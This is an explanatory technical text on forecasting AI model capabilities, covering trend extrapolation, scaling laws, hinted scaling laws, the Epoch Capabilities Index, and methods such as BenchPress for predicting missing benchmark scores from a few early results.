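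A forecaster in early 2026 had reasons to choose either a short or a long window. *METR time horizons now 10x year*, a post on the forum LessWrong, puts growth at about 10 times a year, up from about 3 times before 2024. The post's author expects growth to slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and gets rewards for success, takes up a sizable share of computing budgets. If so, the 89-day line would soon overshoot. In *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, a METR staff member describes forecasting too little progress. The 2019–2025 pace implied a horizon of just under 20 hours by the end of 2026, but a month after making forecasts for the year, the writer found those for software engineering much too conservative.

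Since the data alone can't determine which window to use, the forecaster should fit several and count the differences between their forecasts as part of the error. She should also avoid long extrapolations of exponential measures. When Ho and colleagues extended their capability trend three years ahead and converted the result to a time horizon, they got 17 weeks, with a 95% interval from 2.6 to 30 weeks.

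### Why loss is easier to predict than accuracy

A company planning a large model can also extrapolate over training compute. It trains a series of small models, fits a curve called a scaling law to their results, and extends the curve to the large model's compute. The method works best for training loss, which measures how badly a language model predicts text.

For each word, the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the word that actually came next. If the model gives that word a probability of 10%, the loss is 2.30. If a slightly larger model gives it 12%, the loss falls to 2.12. A developer averages the loss over a very large amount of text, so even a tiny improvement shows up clearly. Hoffmann and colleagues published the best-known scaling law in 2022:

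loss = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

N is the number of adjustable parameters in the model, and D is the number of words or pieces of words in its training data. The developer estimates the other quantities from small models. The second term shrinks as the model grows and the third shrinks as the data grow, so the loss falls smoothly towards E, the part that scaling cannot remove.

Benchmark accuracy follows a less regular trend because it usually gives no credit for partial progress. Suppose a math problem takes 20 steps, and a model has the same independent chance of getting each step right.

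| Chance of getting one step right | Chance of getting all 20 right |
|---|---|
| 70% | 0.08% |
| 80% | 1.2% |
| 90% | 12% |
| 95% | 36% |

The model improves steadily, but on a test of 100 problems it would score about zero, then one, then twelve. A forecaster who saw only the first two scores would have almost nothing to extrapolate, although the model was already getting much better.

Developers therefore often predict accuracy in two stages, first predicting loss from compute and then accuracy from loss. The second stage is less reliable. In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) reanalyzed results from an earlier project that had tested models on 46 tasks. After a simple transformation of the loss, accuracy followed a straight line on 18 of the tasks (39%). On the other 28, accuracy fell as the loss improved, went up and down, was too noisy to use,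 showed no trend, or stayed flat and then suddenly rose.

The relationship also depended on the text used to measure the loss. Lourie and colleagues compared models trained on two text collections, RedPajama and C4, on the question-answering benchmark CoQA. When they measured the loss on C4, the RedPajama models did better at a given loss than the C4 models. When they measured it on computer code, the order reversed.

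They then compared ten tasks that two separate projects both used. Scores on CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test, followed a clean curve in one project but rose and fell in the other, which offered fewer answer choices. Scores on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, showed no trend in one project because its models were too similar in loss, but showed one in the other, whose models covered a wider range.

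The 39% comes from a single project's models and tasks, so it is not a general success rate. Lourie and colleagues also say that better methods may overcome the problem. Still, the tasks were well known, so a forecaster who extends a curve for one benchmark should first check that it has held for that benchmark under the same test settings. Averages over many tasks seem safer to extrapolate. Owen (2024) could predict overall performance on BIG-Bench, a large collection of tasks, from compute, but could not predict performance on individual tasks.

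### Hinted scaling laws

van Adrichem, Bailey and colleagues (2026), in *Hinted Scaling Laws*, tackle the case where the small models score near zero. They make the benchmark easier by giving the models part of the solution, so that even weak models get some problems right. They tried three kinds of hint, each with an adjustable level:

- *Truncation* shows the model the first part of a worked solution, reworded so that it doesn't reveal the answer.
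- *Masking* shows the whole solution with a random share of the words hidden.
- *Logit mixing* combines the model's scores for each possible next word with those of a stronger model, the teacher.

At hint level zero, the model takes the original test. At level 0.5, it sees either half of the solution (truncation) or the whole solution with half of the words hidden (masking).

They tested these on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, using Delphi, a series of openly available models trained with the same recipe on 3 × 10^18 to 10^23 FLOP (arithmetic operations). Without hints, the models score near zero below 10^22 FLOP. With half of the solution masked, every model trained with at least 9 × 10^18 FLOP scores above 7%, so a usable trend begins at about a thousandth of the compute.

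Accuracy rose smoothly with the hint level, and a bigger hint had much the same effect as a bigger model. van Adrichem and colleagues could therefore fit one curve to both:

accuracy = bottom + (top − bottom) / (1 + exp(−(a × scale + b × hint level + c)))

Scale is the logarithm of the compute or of the number of parameters. The full version also includes a minimum accuracy. The ratio of a to b converts between scale and hint level. As an invented example, suppose ten times more compute helps as much as raising the hint level by 0.3. If a small model scores 30% at hint level 0.6, a model with 100 times its compute should score about 30% with no hint. The forecaster fits the curve to small models at all hint levels, then sets the hint level to zero and the scale to the large model's.

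The largest Delphi model scored 25.9% on GSM8K. A curve fitted with logit mixing predicted that score to within 3 percentage points, using only models trained with at most 10^20 FLOP, a thousandth of the largest model's compute. An ordinary scaling law fitted to the same models predicted a score 13 points too low. Adding models up to 10^22 FLOP only reduced that error to 12 points.

The other tests used families of Qwen and Gemma models that had been further trained to follow instructions. The benchmarks were AIME competition problems and Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions from many fields. Across all the families, including Delphi, hints cut the median error on the largest model from 21 percentage points to 4.3. The ordinary method failed worst when it had almost no information. Given only the two smallest Qwen2.5 models, it predicted nearly 100% for a model that scored 12%,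 while the forecast with hints was off by 3 points.

The comparison somewhat favors hints. van Adrichem and colleagues left out of their main results any pairing of model family and benchmark where the models all scored zero or all scored above zero. This makes sense for testing a method meant for near-zero scores, but the ordinary scaling law does worst on those scores. Hints will probably improve a forecast less when the small models already score 20% or 30%.

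The method also has demanding requirements:

- It needs several models of different sizes, trained in the same way. Of the five families, only Delphi was built as such a series.
- Truncation and masking need a correct, readable solution to every problem. They also need models that can use it. The Delphi models below 10^22 FLOP scored at most 12% even when truncation showed them the whole solution.
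- Logit mixing needs a strong teacher that splits text into the same units as the tested model, and access to both models' internal scores. When the teacher came from the same Qwen or Gemma family, the forecasts were poor.
- It benefits from repeated training runs. With up to three runs per compute level, logit mixing missed by 3.3 points on average over nine sets of small Delphi models. With one run it missed by 10.2.

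A company can meet these conditions for its own models, but an outside forecaster usually cannot, because she sees only the finished model and perhaps one or two smaller versions. Nobody has yet shown that the method works on safety tests or on agentic benchmarks, where a model carries out a long task with tools. van Adrichem and colleagues suggest that a hint could replay the start of a successful attempt, but they did not try it. The largest Delphi model, trained with 10^23 FLOP, is also small by current standards. Leading models had passed 10^24 FLOP by about early 2023, according to Erdil's *What AI can currently do is not the story* (2025).

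Hints can also help rank weak models that already exist. On AIME, seven models scored between 0.06% and 0.81%, so telling them apart took many attempts at each problem. One attempt per problem with hints ranked them about as accurately as five attempts without them. But hints change the test, so they add a bias that more attempts cannot remove. van Adrichem and colleagues therefore count the hinted score as equal to eight ordinary attempts per problem and give it less weight as ordinary attempts accumulate. A forecaster faces the same tradeoff between bias and variance with early benchmark results.

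### Using other companies' models

A forecaster without a series of matched models can use public ones, an approach Ruan and colleagues proposed in 2024 as observational scaling laws. They gathered benchmark scores for many existing models and summarized them with principal components. The first component, PC-1, explained about 80% of the variation in scores. They then related compute to capability separately for each model family, because some developers get more capability from the same compute. Finally, they related capability to the score on the benchmark of interest.

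The method requires no training, but it cannot make a forecast for a new model family until some of that family's models have benchmark results. It needs a few of these results to estimate how efficiently the family uses compute, so it combines trend forecasting with partial evaluation.

*Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues, 2025) compares six methods that avoid this problem. Each predicts a benchmark score starting from either the model's release date or its training compute. Some predict the score directly with an S-shaped curve. Others first predict a general measure of capability with a straight line, then use an S-shaped curve to predict the score from that measure. The general measure is either PC-1 or the model's Elo rating on Chatbot Arena, a website where people pick which of two models' answers they prefer.

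Pimpale and colleagues ran a backtest with 38 models and six benchmarks. They sorted the models by date into four groups and predicted each group after the first by fitting each method to all the earlier groups. The table gives the root-mean-squared errors for the best models of their time, in percentage points.

| Intermediate step | Starting from compute | Starting from release date |
|---|---|---|
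| None | 11.9 | 12.5 |
| Elo rating | 19.7 | 9.5 |
| PC-1 | 10.5 | 8.2 |

Release date was a better predictor than compute when combined with a general measure. This is convenient because companies always reveal the date but often hide the compute. It may also make sense for leading models, since the date reflects both rising compute and better training methods. However, the test was small, with few models that were the best of their time and some test periods of only two months.

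A second test in the same paper is more relevant to the choice between early results and a trend. Pimpale and colleagues predicted each benchmark score for all the models, not just the best, from one piece of information at a time. The typical error was 14.6 points using the release date, 10.2 using training compute, 8.0 using the Elo rating, and 6.8 using PC-1 calculated from the model's other five benchmarks. The squared error was more than four times as large using the release date as using the other benchmarks.

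That is a strong result for partial evaluations, but it comes from an easy case. The forecaster had five of the six scores, far more than on a typical launch day, and all the scores came from one leaderboard that ran the tests itself. The release date was also weakest as a predictor here, because many of the models were far from the frontier. It predicted the best models' scores much better, with an error of 8.2 points when combined with PC-1. The two tests cover different models, so 6.8 and 8.2 are not strictly comparable, but the results suggest that other benchmark scores help least with models that are likely to set records.

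### Forecasts for 2025 and what happened

In February 2025, Pimpale and colleagues used models' release dates and Elo ratings to forecast scores on three agentic benchmarks for January 2026. They made one forecast for a simple, uniform test setup and a higher one for the best published setups. At the time, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored about 33% on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real programming problems, with their simple setup and 62% with the best published one.

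Epoch AI later reviewed a survey in which 421 people, most of them fairly new to AI, had forecast scores on five benchmarks for the end of 2025. We can check both sets of forecasts against the same outcomes because their target dates are almost the same. The table's trend column gives the forecast for the best setups, except on RE-Bench, for which Pimpale and colleagues made only one forecast. The starting scores include those of o3, which OpenAI announced in December 2024.

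| Benchmark | Best score at the start | Trend forecast | Median in the survey | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified (programming) | 71.7% | 87% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity) | 35% | 66% | 62% | 82% |
| RE-Bench (AI research; experts score 1) | 0.61 | 0.73 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| OSWorld (computer use) | 24.5% | none | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (hard mathematics) | 24% | none | 40% | 40.7% |

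The trend forecast was closer than the survey on SWE-bench Verified and Cybench, but only by one and four points respectively. On RE-Bench the survey was nearly exact, while the trend forecast missed most of the improvement. Pimpale and colleagues had warned that this forecast might be too low, because their data came from testers who had made little effort to bring out the models' abilities and because their method did not account for the new reasoning models. Their central estimate was that AI would match the experts' score around December 2026, about a year later than it did, but their 95% interval ran from August 2025 to May 2033. An interval that wide is hard to prove wrong and not much use for planning. The RE-Bench result is also partial, since it comes from one model on five of the seven tasks.

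The simple-setup forecasts of 54% for SWE-bench Verified and 55% for Cybench can't be checked against these outcomes, because the outcomes are the best scores from any setup. The comparison would count a difference in elicitation as error in the trend forecast.

For the four benchmarks scored in percent, the survey's median forecast was off by 10 points on average. A forecast of no change from the starting scores would have been off by 30, but even a rough trend line would have beaten that forecast.

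Their uncertainty was also about right for benchmarks. Some participants gave ranges that they thought had an 80% chance of containing the outcome, and 70% to 87% of those ranges did, depending on the benchmark. This is reassuring, but the evidence is weaker than it looks. The roughly 130 to 150 people who gave ranges for a benchmark were all judged on the same outcome, so there were really only five tests, and their results were related.

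Epoch AI suggests two reasons why the Cybench forecasts were so far off. Some participants reasoned from how hard the benchmark seemed instead of extending its trend, and many thought companies would avoid reporting high scores on a test of hacking ability. The second group was forecasting reporting as much as capability.

OpenAI announced that o3 had scored about 25% on FrontierMath, where the previous record was 2%. The survey's median forecast was around 30% below the eventual outcome before the announcement and around 10% above it afterwards. The early score therefore improved the forecast, although people overreacted slightly. The Epoch AI review reports that its own writer overreacted more, expecting a year-end score well above 50%. The announced score came from OpenAI's own test, whereas the highest score Epoch AI measured for o3 was 18.7%.

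Forecasts of AI's wider effects were worse. The median forecast for the combined annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI was $16 billion, but the actual figure was $30.4 billion, and only 58% of participants' 80% ranges contained it. The survey had given participants an outdated starting figure of $4.7 billion. But many expected revenue to double or triple in a year, which would have produced at most $19.2 billion even from the later figure of $6.4 billion. Revenue grew from that later figure by a factor of 4.8. The obvious method, extending a past growth rate, failed because growth sped up.

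### What extrapolation can and cannot predict

Epoch AI's *AI in 2030*, a report commissioned by Google DeepMind, argues that trend extrapolation should be the default forecast. The forecaster measures recent growth, looks into its causes and assumes that it will continue unless she finds a clear reason it won't. This assumption is reasonable because once performance on a task has started to improve with scale, it tends to keep improving predictably. To lower her estimate because of a commonly predicted obstacle, such as a shortage of data or electricity, she needs evidence that it will hold progress back before the forecast date.

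Erdil objects that extrapolation ties forecasts to what AI can do now. He notes that a list of important AI abilities published by Andrew Ng in 2016 contained none of the abilities that stood out in 2025, such as programming, mathematics, image generation and answering questions. Anyone extending the trends of 2016 would have predicted better versions of that year's systems. Benchmarks on which AI scores near zero cause a similar problem, because extending a straight line through those scores can put success decades away when it is about to happen.

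Erdil's alternative is to reason from the difficulty of the task, using the human brain as proof of what is possible. Developers already have enough compute to match his estimates of what the brain uses, but they lack an algorithm as good. He puts the compute needed to find one somewhere between the total people have used so far, perhaps 10^26 to 10^30 FLOP, and an upper limit of 10^45 based on evolution. If every power of ten in that range is equally likely, a thousandfold increase by 2030 gives about a 20% chance of finding one, which he halves to allow for errors in his model. The estimate depends heavily on that assumption, and it can't be used to forecast the score of a model due next month.

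The two sides disagree less than they seem to. Erdil grants that extrapolation is often more reliable for forecasting the pace of progress on tasks that AI can already do at least minimally. *AI in 2030* acknowledges that it cannot predict when AI will manage tasks that show no progress yet, and treats its forecasts as a minimum. Both arguments favor using the trend to forecast a new model's score on a benchmark where its predecessors got 30%. Neither helps much with a forecast if the predecessors all scored zero, although giving the models hints might reveal progress that the ordinary scores hide.

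Changes in how developers build models are harder to forecast from a trend, even on familiar benchmarks. Ho and colleagues found that a line fitted at the start of September 2024 would have slightly underestimated the following year's capabilities, because reasoning models arrived that month. They chose the date as a worst case, so a slight underestimate is a fairly good result for the frontier as a whole. Errors for individual models were larger. In December, o1 scored about eight points above Epoch AI's line for non-reasoning models. The first two reasoning models, o1-preview and o1-mini, had already scored three and four points above that line in September. Those gaps were small enough to be chance, but they were the first sign in the scores that the old trend was no longer accurate.

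## Turning a few benchmark scores into a capability estimate

A forecaster can weigh a new model's first scores against the trend only if both are on the same scale. She converts a score by using the benchmark's curve to find the capability at which that score would be expected. She also needs the error of that estimate, because it determines how much weight the estimate should get.

### Inverting a single score

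Solving the ECI's curve for capability gives:

capability = difficulty + ln(score / (1 − score)) / slope

The logarithm in this formula is the logit of the score. It is zero at 50%, positive above that and negative below. A model that scores 72% on ARC-AGI has a logit of 0.94. Dividing by ARC-AGI's slope of 0.21 gives 4.5 points, and adding its difficulty of 145.4 gives a capability estimate of 149.9. The same score on WeirdML would give 157.2, because WeirdML is equally difficult but has a slope of only 0.08.

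On a multiple-choice test, the forecaster should first remove the effect of guessing. With four answer choices, guessing gets 25% right on average, so she subtracts 25 points from the raw score and divides by the remaining 75. A raw score of 62.5% becomes 50%.

Scores scatter around the curve for several reasons, including luck, differences in test settings and each model's particular strengths. In Epoch AI's *Methodology*, the standard deviation of this scatter is:

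score error = 2 × noise × √(p(1 − p))

Here p is the expected score, and the noise is the benchmark's scatter at an expected score of 50%. To convert this into ECI points, the forecaster divides by the steepness of the curve. One ECI point changes the expected score by slope × p(1 − p), so:

capability error = 2 × noise / (slope × √(p(1 − p)))

She doesn't know the expected score, so she uses the observed one. The noise differs between benchmarks, and Epoch AI's fit starts from a typical value of about 0.1. The table assumes 0.08 for both benchmarks.

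| Score | ARC-AGI: implied ECI | ARC-AGI: error | WeirdML: implied ECI | WeirdML: error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 145.4 | 1.5 | 145.4 | 4.0 |
| 80% | 152.0 | 1.9 | 162.7 | 5.0 |
| 95% | 159.4 | 3.5 | 182.2 | 9.2 |
| 99% | 167.3 | 7.7 | 202.8 | 20.1 |

A 50% score on ARC-AGI gives about as precise a capability estimate as the trend line for record-setting models, which is typically off by 1.3 or 1.4 points a few months ahead. A 50% score on WeirdML gives a much less precise estimate, and a 99% score on either benchmark is close to useless.

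Near the top of the curve, the error is also lopsided, so the true capability could be much further above the estimate than below it. A score of 95% on ARC-AGI implies an ECI of 159.4, but the score error is 3.5 percentage points. A score 3.5 points lower would imply an ECI of 156.7, and one 3.5 points higher would imply 165.3.

The simpler calculation given earlier, which treats a benchmark as a sensor, assumes the same score error at every point on the curve. Under that assumption, a score of 50% on FrontierMath Tier 4 implies an ECI of 161.6 ± 0.75. The capability error is noise / (slope × p(1 − p)), which matches the formula above at 50% but grows much faster towards the extremes. At 95% on ARC-AGI, it is 8.0 points instead of 3.5.

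Assuming the same noise at every score is too pessimistic near the top of the scale, because scores cannot exceed 100%. A model with an expected score of 95% cannot score eight points higher. The assumption can also make the error in the middle look too small. The noise is estimated from the average gap between actual scores and the curve, and if many models score near zero, where the gaps are small, they pull that average down. Many models scored near zero on FrontierMath Tier 4 for most of its history, so 0.75 may be optimistic.

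### How Epoch AI fits the curves

The forecaster can take a benchmark's difficulty and slope as given, but Epoch AI has to estimate them. Estimating a benchmark's difficulty requires an estimate of how capable the models that took it are, which in turn depends on how difficult the benchmarks are. Epoch AI therefore estimates every capability, difficulty and slope at once.

Ho and colleagues originally did this with least squares, choosing the values that brought the curves closest to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. Their error bars showed how far they could move a model's estimated capability before the fit became 5% worse. These bars show which estimates are less certain, but not how likely the true value is to lie inside them.

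The current Bayesian version draws thousands of complete sets of capabilities, difficulties and slopes, in proportion to how plausible each set is given the scores. Epoch AI publishes a model's average capability across these sets as its ECI, and the range from the 5th to the 95th percentile as its 90% interval. If the scores leave a benchmark's difficulty uncertain, that difficulty varies more across the sets, which widens the intervals of the models tested on it.

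A Bayesian model also needs assumptions about which values are plausible before any scores are added. For capability and difficulty, Epoch AI treats all values in a very wide range as equally likely, so a new model's estimate isn't pulled towards its predecessor's. For slopes and noise, it estimates typical values from all the benchmarks. The fewer scores a benchmark has, the more its estimated slope depends on the typical slope rather than on its own scores.

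The scores alone don't determine the scale. Adding ten points to every capability and every difficulty would leave all the expected scores unchanged, and so would doubling every capability and difficulty while halving the slopes. Epoch AI fixes the scale by holding its two reference models, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5, at the same values in every set. These two models therefore have no error bars, and every other model's interval describes its position relative to them.

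The error formula helps explain Epoch AI's rule that a model needs at least four scores between 10% and 90%. Outside that range, the capability error is more than 1.6 times as large as at 50%, and it rises quickly as scores approach 0% or 100%. If a model meets the rule, the fit includes all its scores, even the extreme ones, which still help rule out much lower or much higher capabilities.

A model may not have four usable scores on launch day, but a forecaster can still estimate its capability from the published curves. Those curves can be wrong, especially for new benchmarks. Ho and colleagues thought their fit probably overestimated the difficulty of the newest benchmarks, because few models had yet scored well on them. If a benchmark's estimated difficulty is three points too high, every capability inferred from it is also three points too high. An older benchmark on which many models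 have scored between 20% and 80% is a safer basis for an estimate.

### Combining several scores

With two or more scores, the forecaster should weight each implied capability by its precision, one divided by its squared error. For example, a model might score 72% on ARC-AGI and 50% on WeirdML, again with a noise of 0.08.

| Benchmark | Implied ECI | Error | Precision | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
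| ARC-AGI | 149.9 | 1.7 | 0.35 | 85% |
| WeirdML | 145.4 | 4.0 | 0.06 | 15% |
| Combined | 149.2 | 1.6 | 0.41 | |

The combined error is one divided by the square root of the total precision. Adding WeirdML to ARC-AGI only reduces the error from 1.7 to 1.6, because WeirdML adds little precision. A simple average of the two estimates would have an error of 2.2, which is worse than using ARC-AGI alone.

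The forecaster should also check whether the scores are consistent. These two estimates are 4.5 points apart, and the expected error of their difference is 4.3, so the gap is unremarkable. A gap of 15 points would suggest the model is unusually strong in one area, or that someone ran one of the tests differently.

Combined scores predict other measures of capability better than most single benchmarks do. Ho and colleagues compared their capability estimates with the logarithm of METR's time horizons and found an R² of 0.85, meaning that the estimates explained 85% of the variation between models. The median R² for the 18 individual benchmarks with enough data was 0.62. FrontierMath alone reached 0.97, but that figure is based on only about ten models.

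The combined error of 1.6 assumes that the two scores have independent errors. If they don't, more scores help less. For n equally precise scores:

squared error of the average = (error of one score)² × (r + (1 − r)/n)

Here r is the correlation between the errors of any two scores. The table uses an invented error of 3 ECI points per score.

| Number of scores | Error if independent | Error if r = 0.3 |
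|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| 4 | 1.5 | 2.1 |
| 10 | 0.9 | 1.8 |
| 40 | 0.5 | 1.7 |

If the scores' errors were independent, adding scores would eventually reduce the error in the estimate to zero, but with a correlation of 0.3 it can never fall below 1.6 points. The first four scores then provide most of the precision that forty would, which is encouraging for a forecaster on launch day. Adding more scores of the same sort will not reveal the remaining error, though.

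Such correlations are likely because companies build models with different strengths. Ho and colleagues found that Claude models did better on SWE-bench Verified than their capability estimates implied, and that several did worse on GeoBench, which requires models to interpret images. Google's Gemini models showed roughly the reverse pattern. If a new Claude model launches with four programming scores, all four may overstate its general capability for the same reason. Epoch AI's statistical model has no term for errors shared between an AI model's scores, so its intervals are probably too narrow for specialized models.

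### Predicting the missing scores

Sometimes a forecaster wants to predict a model's score on a particular benchmark that nobody has run on the model yet. She could estimate the model's capability and read the expected score off that benchmark's curve. BenchPress, a method that Zeng and Papailiopoulos developed at Microsoft Research, predicts the missing scores directly from the known ones, without using a capability scale.

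It works on their mostly empty table of 84 models and 133 benchmarks, in four steps:

1. Convert every percentage score to its logit, which spreads out scores near 0% and 100%.
2. Subtract each benchmark's average and divide by its standard deviation, so that easy and hard benchmarks become comparable.
3. Fit the formula below to the known scores and use it to fill in the empty cells.
4. Reverse the first two steps to turn the results back into percentages.

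The formula in the third step is:

predicted value = overall average + model offset + benchmark offset + (model factor 1 × benchmark factor 1) + (model factor 2 × benchmark factor 2)

The model offset measures a model's general strength, and the factors adjust for the kind of benchmark. Suppose a model's known scores are on average 0.8 standard deviations above those of other models, and the factors add 0.2 for a coding benchmark. The method then predicts that the model will be one standard deviation above average on that benchmark. If the benchmark's average logit is 0 and its standard deviation is 1, the predicted score is 73%.

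The program estimates the factors from the known scores. It holds the benchmarks' factors fixed and finds the best-fitting factors for the models, then does the reverse, and repeats both steps until the values settle. A penalty on large factors keeps a model with few scores from getting extreme values.

To test BenchPress, Zeng and Papailiopoulos hid half of each model's known scores and predicted them from the rest of the table. The median error was 4.6 percentage points, compared with about 10 when they predicted each benchmark's average for every model. In August 2026 they repeated the test on a larger table of 129 models and 253 benchmarks, and the error was 4.4 points.

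They also gave GPT-5.5 the known scores, along with those of five similar models, and asked it to predict the hidden ones. Its median error was 3.5 points when the prompt included the names of the models and benchmarks, and 4.7 points when it didn't. With the names, GPT-5.5 could use information about the models from its training, possibly including the scores themselves. That advantage would largely disappear for a model released after GPT-5.5 was trained.

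About four-fifths of the scores in BenchPress's data came from the models' own developers, and test settings varied, so the method predicts what a developer or leaderboard would probably report. A careful independent test could give a different result.

Predicted scores don't count as additional evidence. If a forecaster has four scores, uses them to predict forty more and then averages all forty-four, she has only four measurements. Treating the predictions as independent would make her error bar far too narrow.

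### Choosing which benchmarks to run

An independent tester with a small budget can choose which benchmarks to run first. Zeng and Papailiopoulos looked for the best set by starting with the single benchmark that most improved predictions of all the other scores, then adding the next best one until they had ten. They did this twice, once choosing from all the benchmarks and once from a list of cheap ones.

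| | Any benchmark | Cheap benchmarks only |
|---|---|---|
| First five chosen | GPQA Diamond, Humanity's Last Exam, Codeforces, MMLU-Pro, ARC-AGI-1 | GPQA Diamond, MMLU-Pro, Aider Polyglot, MATH-500, AIME 2026 |
| Median error | 3.93 points | 4.55 points |

GPQA Diamond has 198 graduate-level science questions, and MMLU-Pro covers many academic subjects. Codeforces and Aider Polyglot test programming. The cheap set is only 0.6 points less accurate. When Zeng and Papailiopoulos tried all 53,130 sets of five from the cheap list, the best one had an error of 4.47, so choosing one benchmark at a time had barely increased the error.

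The chosen sets beat random ones at every size from one to ten, and Zeng and Papailiopoulos conclude that the choice of benchmarks matters far more than their number. But the number still matters, since in their separate test on newly released models, ten randomly chosen scores predicted much better than one.

The best set of benchmarks also depends on the purpose. When the goal was to predict which of two models would score higher, GPQA Diamond still came first, but BrowseComp, a test of finding information online, came second. GPQA Diamond alone was enough to order 79% of pairs correctly when the two models' true scores differed by at least five points, and using the best five benchmarks raised this to 86%.

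A tester should expect larger errors than these, for two reasons. Zeng and Papailiopoulos chose the benchmarks using the same table on which they measured the errors, so the low errors may partly reflect quirks of that table. They also counted each measured score given to the method as a prediction with zero error. Five benchmarks for each of 84 models make up to 420 of the table's 2,604 known scores, or 16%. If all 420 were present, the reported median of 3.93 would be about the 40th percentile of the errors on scores the method had to predict. Zeng and Papailiopoulos acknowledge both points and advise testers to repeat the benchmark selection for any new table.

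GPQA Diamond separates the many older and smaller models in the table well, but the best models now score around 95% on it, and a score at that level is weak evidence about a frontier model's capability. *One Capability or Many?* (2026) cites a finding that nearly half of sixty benchmarks are already saturated, and that older ones are more likely to be. If a model is likely to set a record, a tester should replace the saturated benchmarks in the set with harder ones, even if the harder ones did worse in the search.

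### How far to trust a predicted score

Some predictions miss by much more than the median error. BenchPress gives each prediction a 90% interval, based on the size of its errors on other hidden scores. These intervals are about 27 points wide, so if the prediction is 60%, the score is probably between about 46% and 74%. That may be precise enough to decide whether a test is worth running, but not to rank two close competitors.

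Zeng and Papailiopoulos tested 16 possible reasons why some scores are harder to predict than others. Eight had a clear effect on both of their error measures, even after a correction for the number of tests. A score is easier to predict if:

- the benchmark has scores from many other models, those scores are close together, and another benchmark closely tracks it;
- the model already has many known scores, and another model has a similar profile;
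- the model is a reasoning model with high scores, and the table includes other recent models.

Removing all the other benchmarks in the same category, or all the other models from the same company, had no clear effect on prediction accuracy. Coding scores, for example, can be predicted without any other coding scores in the table. Subject and company may still matter, since the tests may have been too weak to detect a small effect.

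High-scoring models may seem easier to predict than they are, because their scores bunch together near 100% and even a poor prediction can miss by only a few percentage points. On ARC-AGI, a miss of two percentage points at 97% corresponds to more than three ECI points, while a miss of five percentage points at 50% corresponds to only one.

A frontier launch is a mixed case by the same list. The new model is usually a reasoning model with high scores, and the table may contain recent competitors. But few of the new model's scores are known, and it may be stronger than every model in the table. Zeng and Papailiopoulos cite Zhang and colleagues (2025), who found such predictions reliable only when the new model performs similarly to the models used for fitting.

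Scores on new benchmarks are also harder to predict. In a test on 23 benchmarks, 80% intervals were 32 points wide when only five other models had scores on the benchmark and 23 points wide when twenty did.

Zeng and Papailiopoulos also trained a small neural network to estimate the likely error of each prediction from features such as the number of known scores and how much different prediction methods disagree. On the 20% of predictions rated most reliable, the median error was 1.8 points. A tester can accept those predictions and spend her budget on the benchmarks where the methods disagree.

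### One capability or several

The ECI describes a model with one number, while BenchPress uses an offset and two factors. Several studies have found that one number captures most of the differences between models. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) analyzed 156 models on 10 common benchmarks and found that a single factor explained 75% of the variation. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) reviews an earlier analysis that found three factors across 29 models (comprehension, language modeling and reasoning), but they overlapped, with a correlation of 0.51 between comprehension and reasoning.

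Zeng and Papailiopoulos chose two factors because that number predicted hidden scores best. In the completed table, the main pattern was general capability, and scores on all 133 benchmarks rose with it. The second pattern separated long-context and coding benchmarks from competition mathematics and online search. In the parts of the table with no missing scores, two patterns explained over 90% of the variation. That figure is less impressive because one of those parts had only six models, and a few patterns can always explain most of the differences between so few.

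How much of the variation in scores a single factor explains also depends on which models are in the sample. Suppose models vary in general capability by 15 points (one standard deviation) and in their strength on a particular subject by 3 points. Squaring these gives 225 and 9, so general capability accounts for 96% of the variation. If frontier models differ in general capability by only 2 points and still differ by 3 on the subject, the squares are 4 and 9, and general capability accounts for 31%. A single number can therefore summarize the full range of models very well but be a poor guide to which of two leading models is better at programming.

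A version of the ECI from August 2026 has four axes: fluid intelligence, scientific knowledge and reasoning, agentic capabilities, and older question-answering tests. It predicted scores left out of the fit clearly better than a single index did. But its table of scores was only 6% full, with about six scores per test-taker. Without further assumptions, repeated runs produced different sets of axes.

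The fit became stable only after its developers added two assumptions. First, they included human groups as test-takers and assumed that experts are at least as good as generalists on every axis. Second, they assumed that each new release in a model family tends to improve on the last. The second assumption is a problem when comparing early results with a trend, because it builds a trend into the capability estimates.

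Four launch scores are too few to estimate four abilities. For an overall target such as the ECI, the forecaster should use one number and widen the error bar to account for specialization. For programming ability, she should give most of the weight to programming benchmarks.

Better statistical descriptions of the scores don't always make better predictions. *One Capability or Many?* used 421 model configurations to test how benchmarks group into factors and whether those factors help predict scores. The two kinds of test gave conflicting results for economic benchmarks, which measure performance on paid work. The prediction tests re-estimated the factors without the benchmark being predicted. This avoids the problem with how BenchPress chose its benchmarks, which was that it used the same scores for selection and testing.

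### Running part of a benchmark

A tester can also save money by running only some of the items in each benchmark. Many methods choose items using earlier models' answers, for example those that separate strong models from weak ones. According to *EffiEval* (2025), such methods rely on results from 400 to 5,000 models per benchmark, which no new benchmark has. They also assume that future models will fail on the same kinds of items as past ones.

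*Scales++* (2025) avoids both problems by choosing questions according to the mental skills they require. Using 2% of Humanity's Last Exam, about 50 questions, it predicted the full score with an average error of 2.9 percentage points. With 50 randomly drawn questions, the average error would be about 3.4 points for a model with a true score of 10% and about 4.5 points for one with a true score of 20%. The selection probably helps, but much of the accuracy comes from the models' low scores on this benchmark.

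Random selection can work well if the subset is large enough. *MINCE* (2026) uses a few models to find how many random items each benchmark needs, then gives every later model the same items. This cut MMLU-Pro by 88%, to roughly 1,400 questions, but cut IFEval, a much smaller test of following instructions, by only 54%, to about 250. Scores changed by at most 2.6 points in the main tests. On MMLU, the predecessor of MMLU-Pro, scores changed on average one-twelfth as much as they did with tinyBenchmarks, which selects items using past results.

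If an evaluation has fewer than 20 data points, even the error bar is hard to estimate. AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, has released software called HiBayES for this situation. Like Epoch AI's treatment of slopes, it uses a hierarchical model, in which each estimate also draws on related results.

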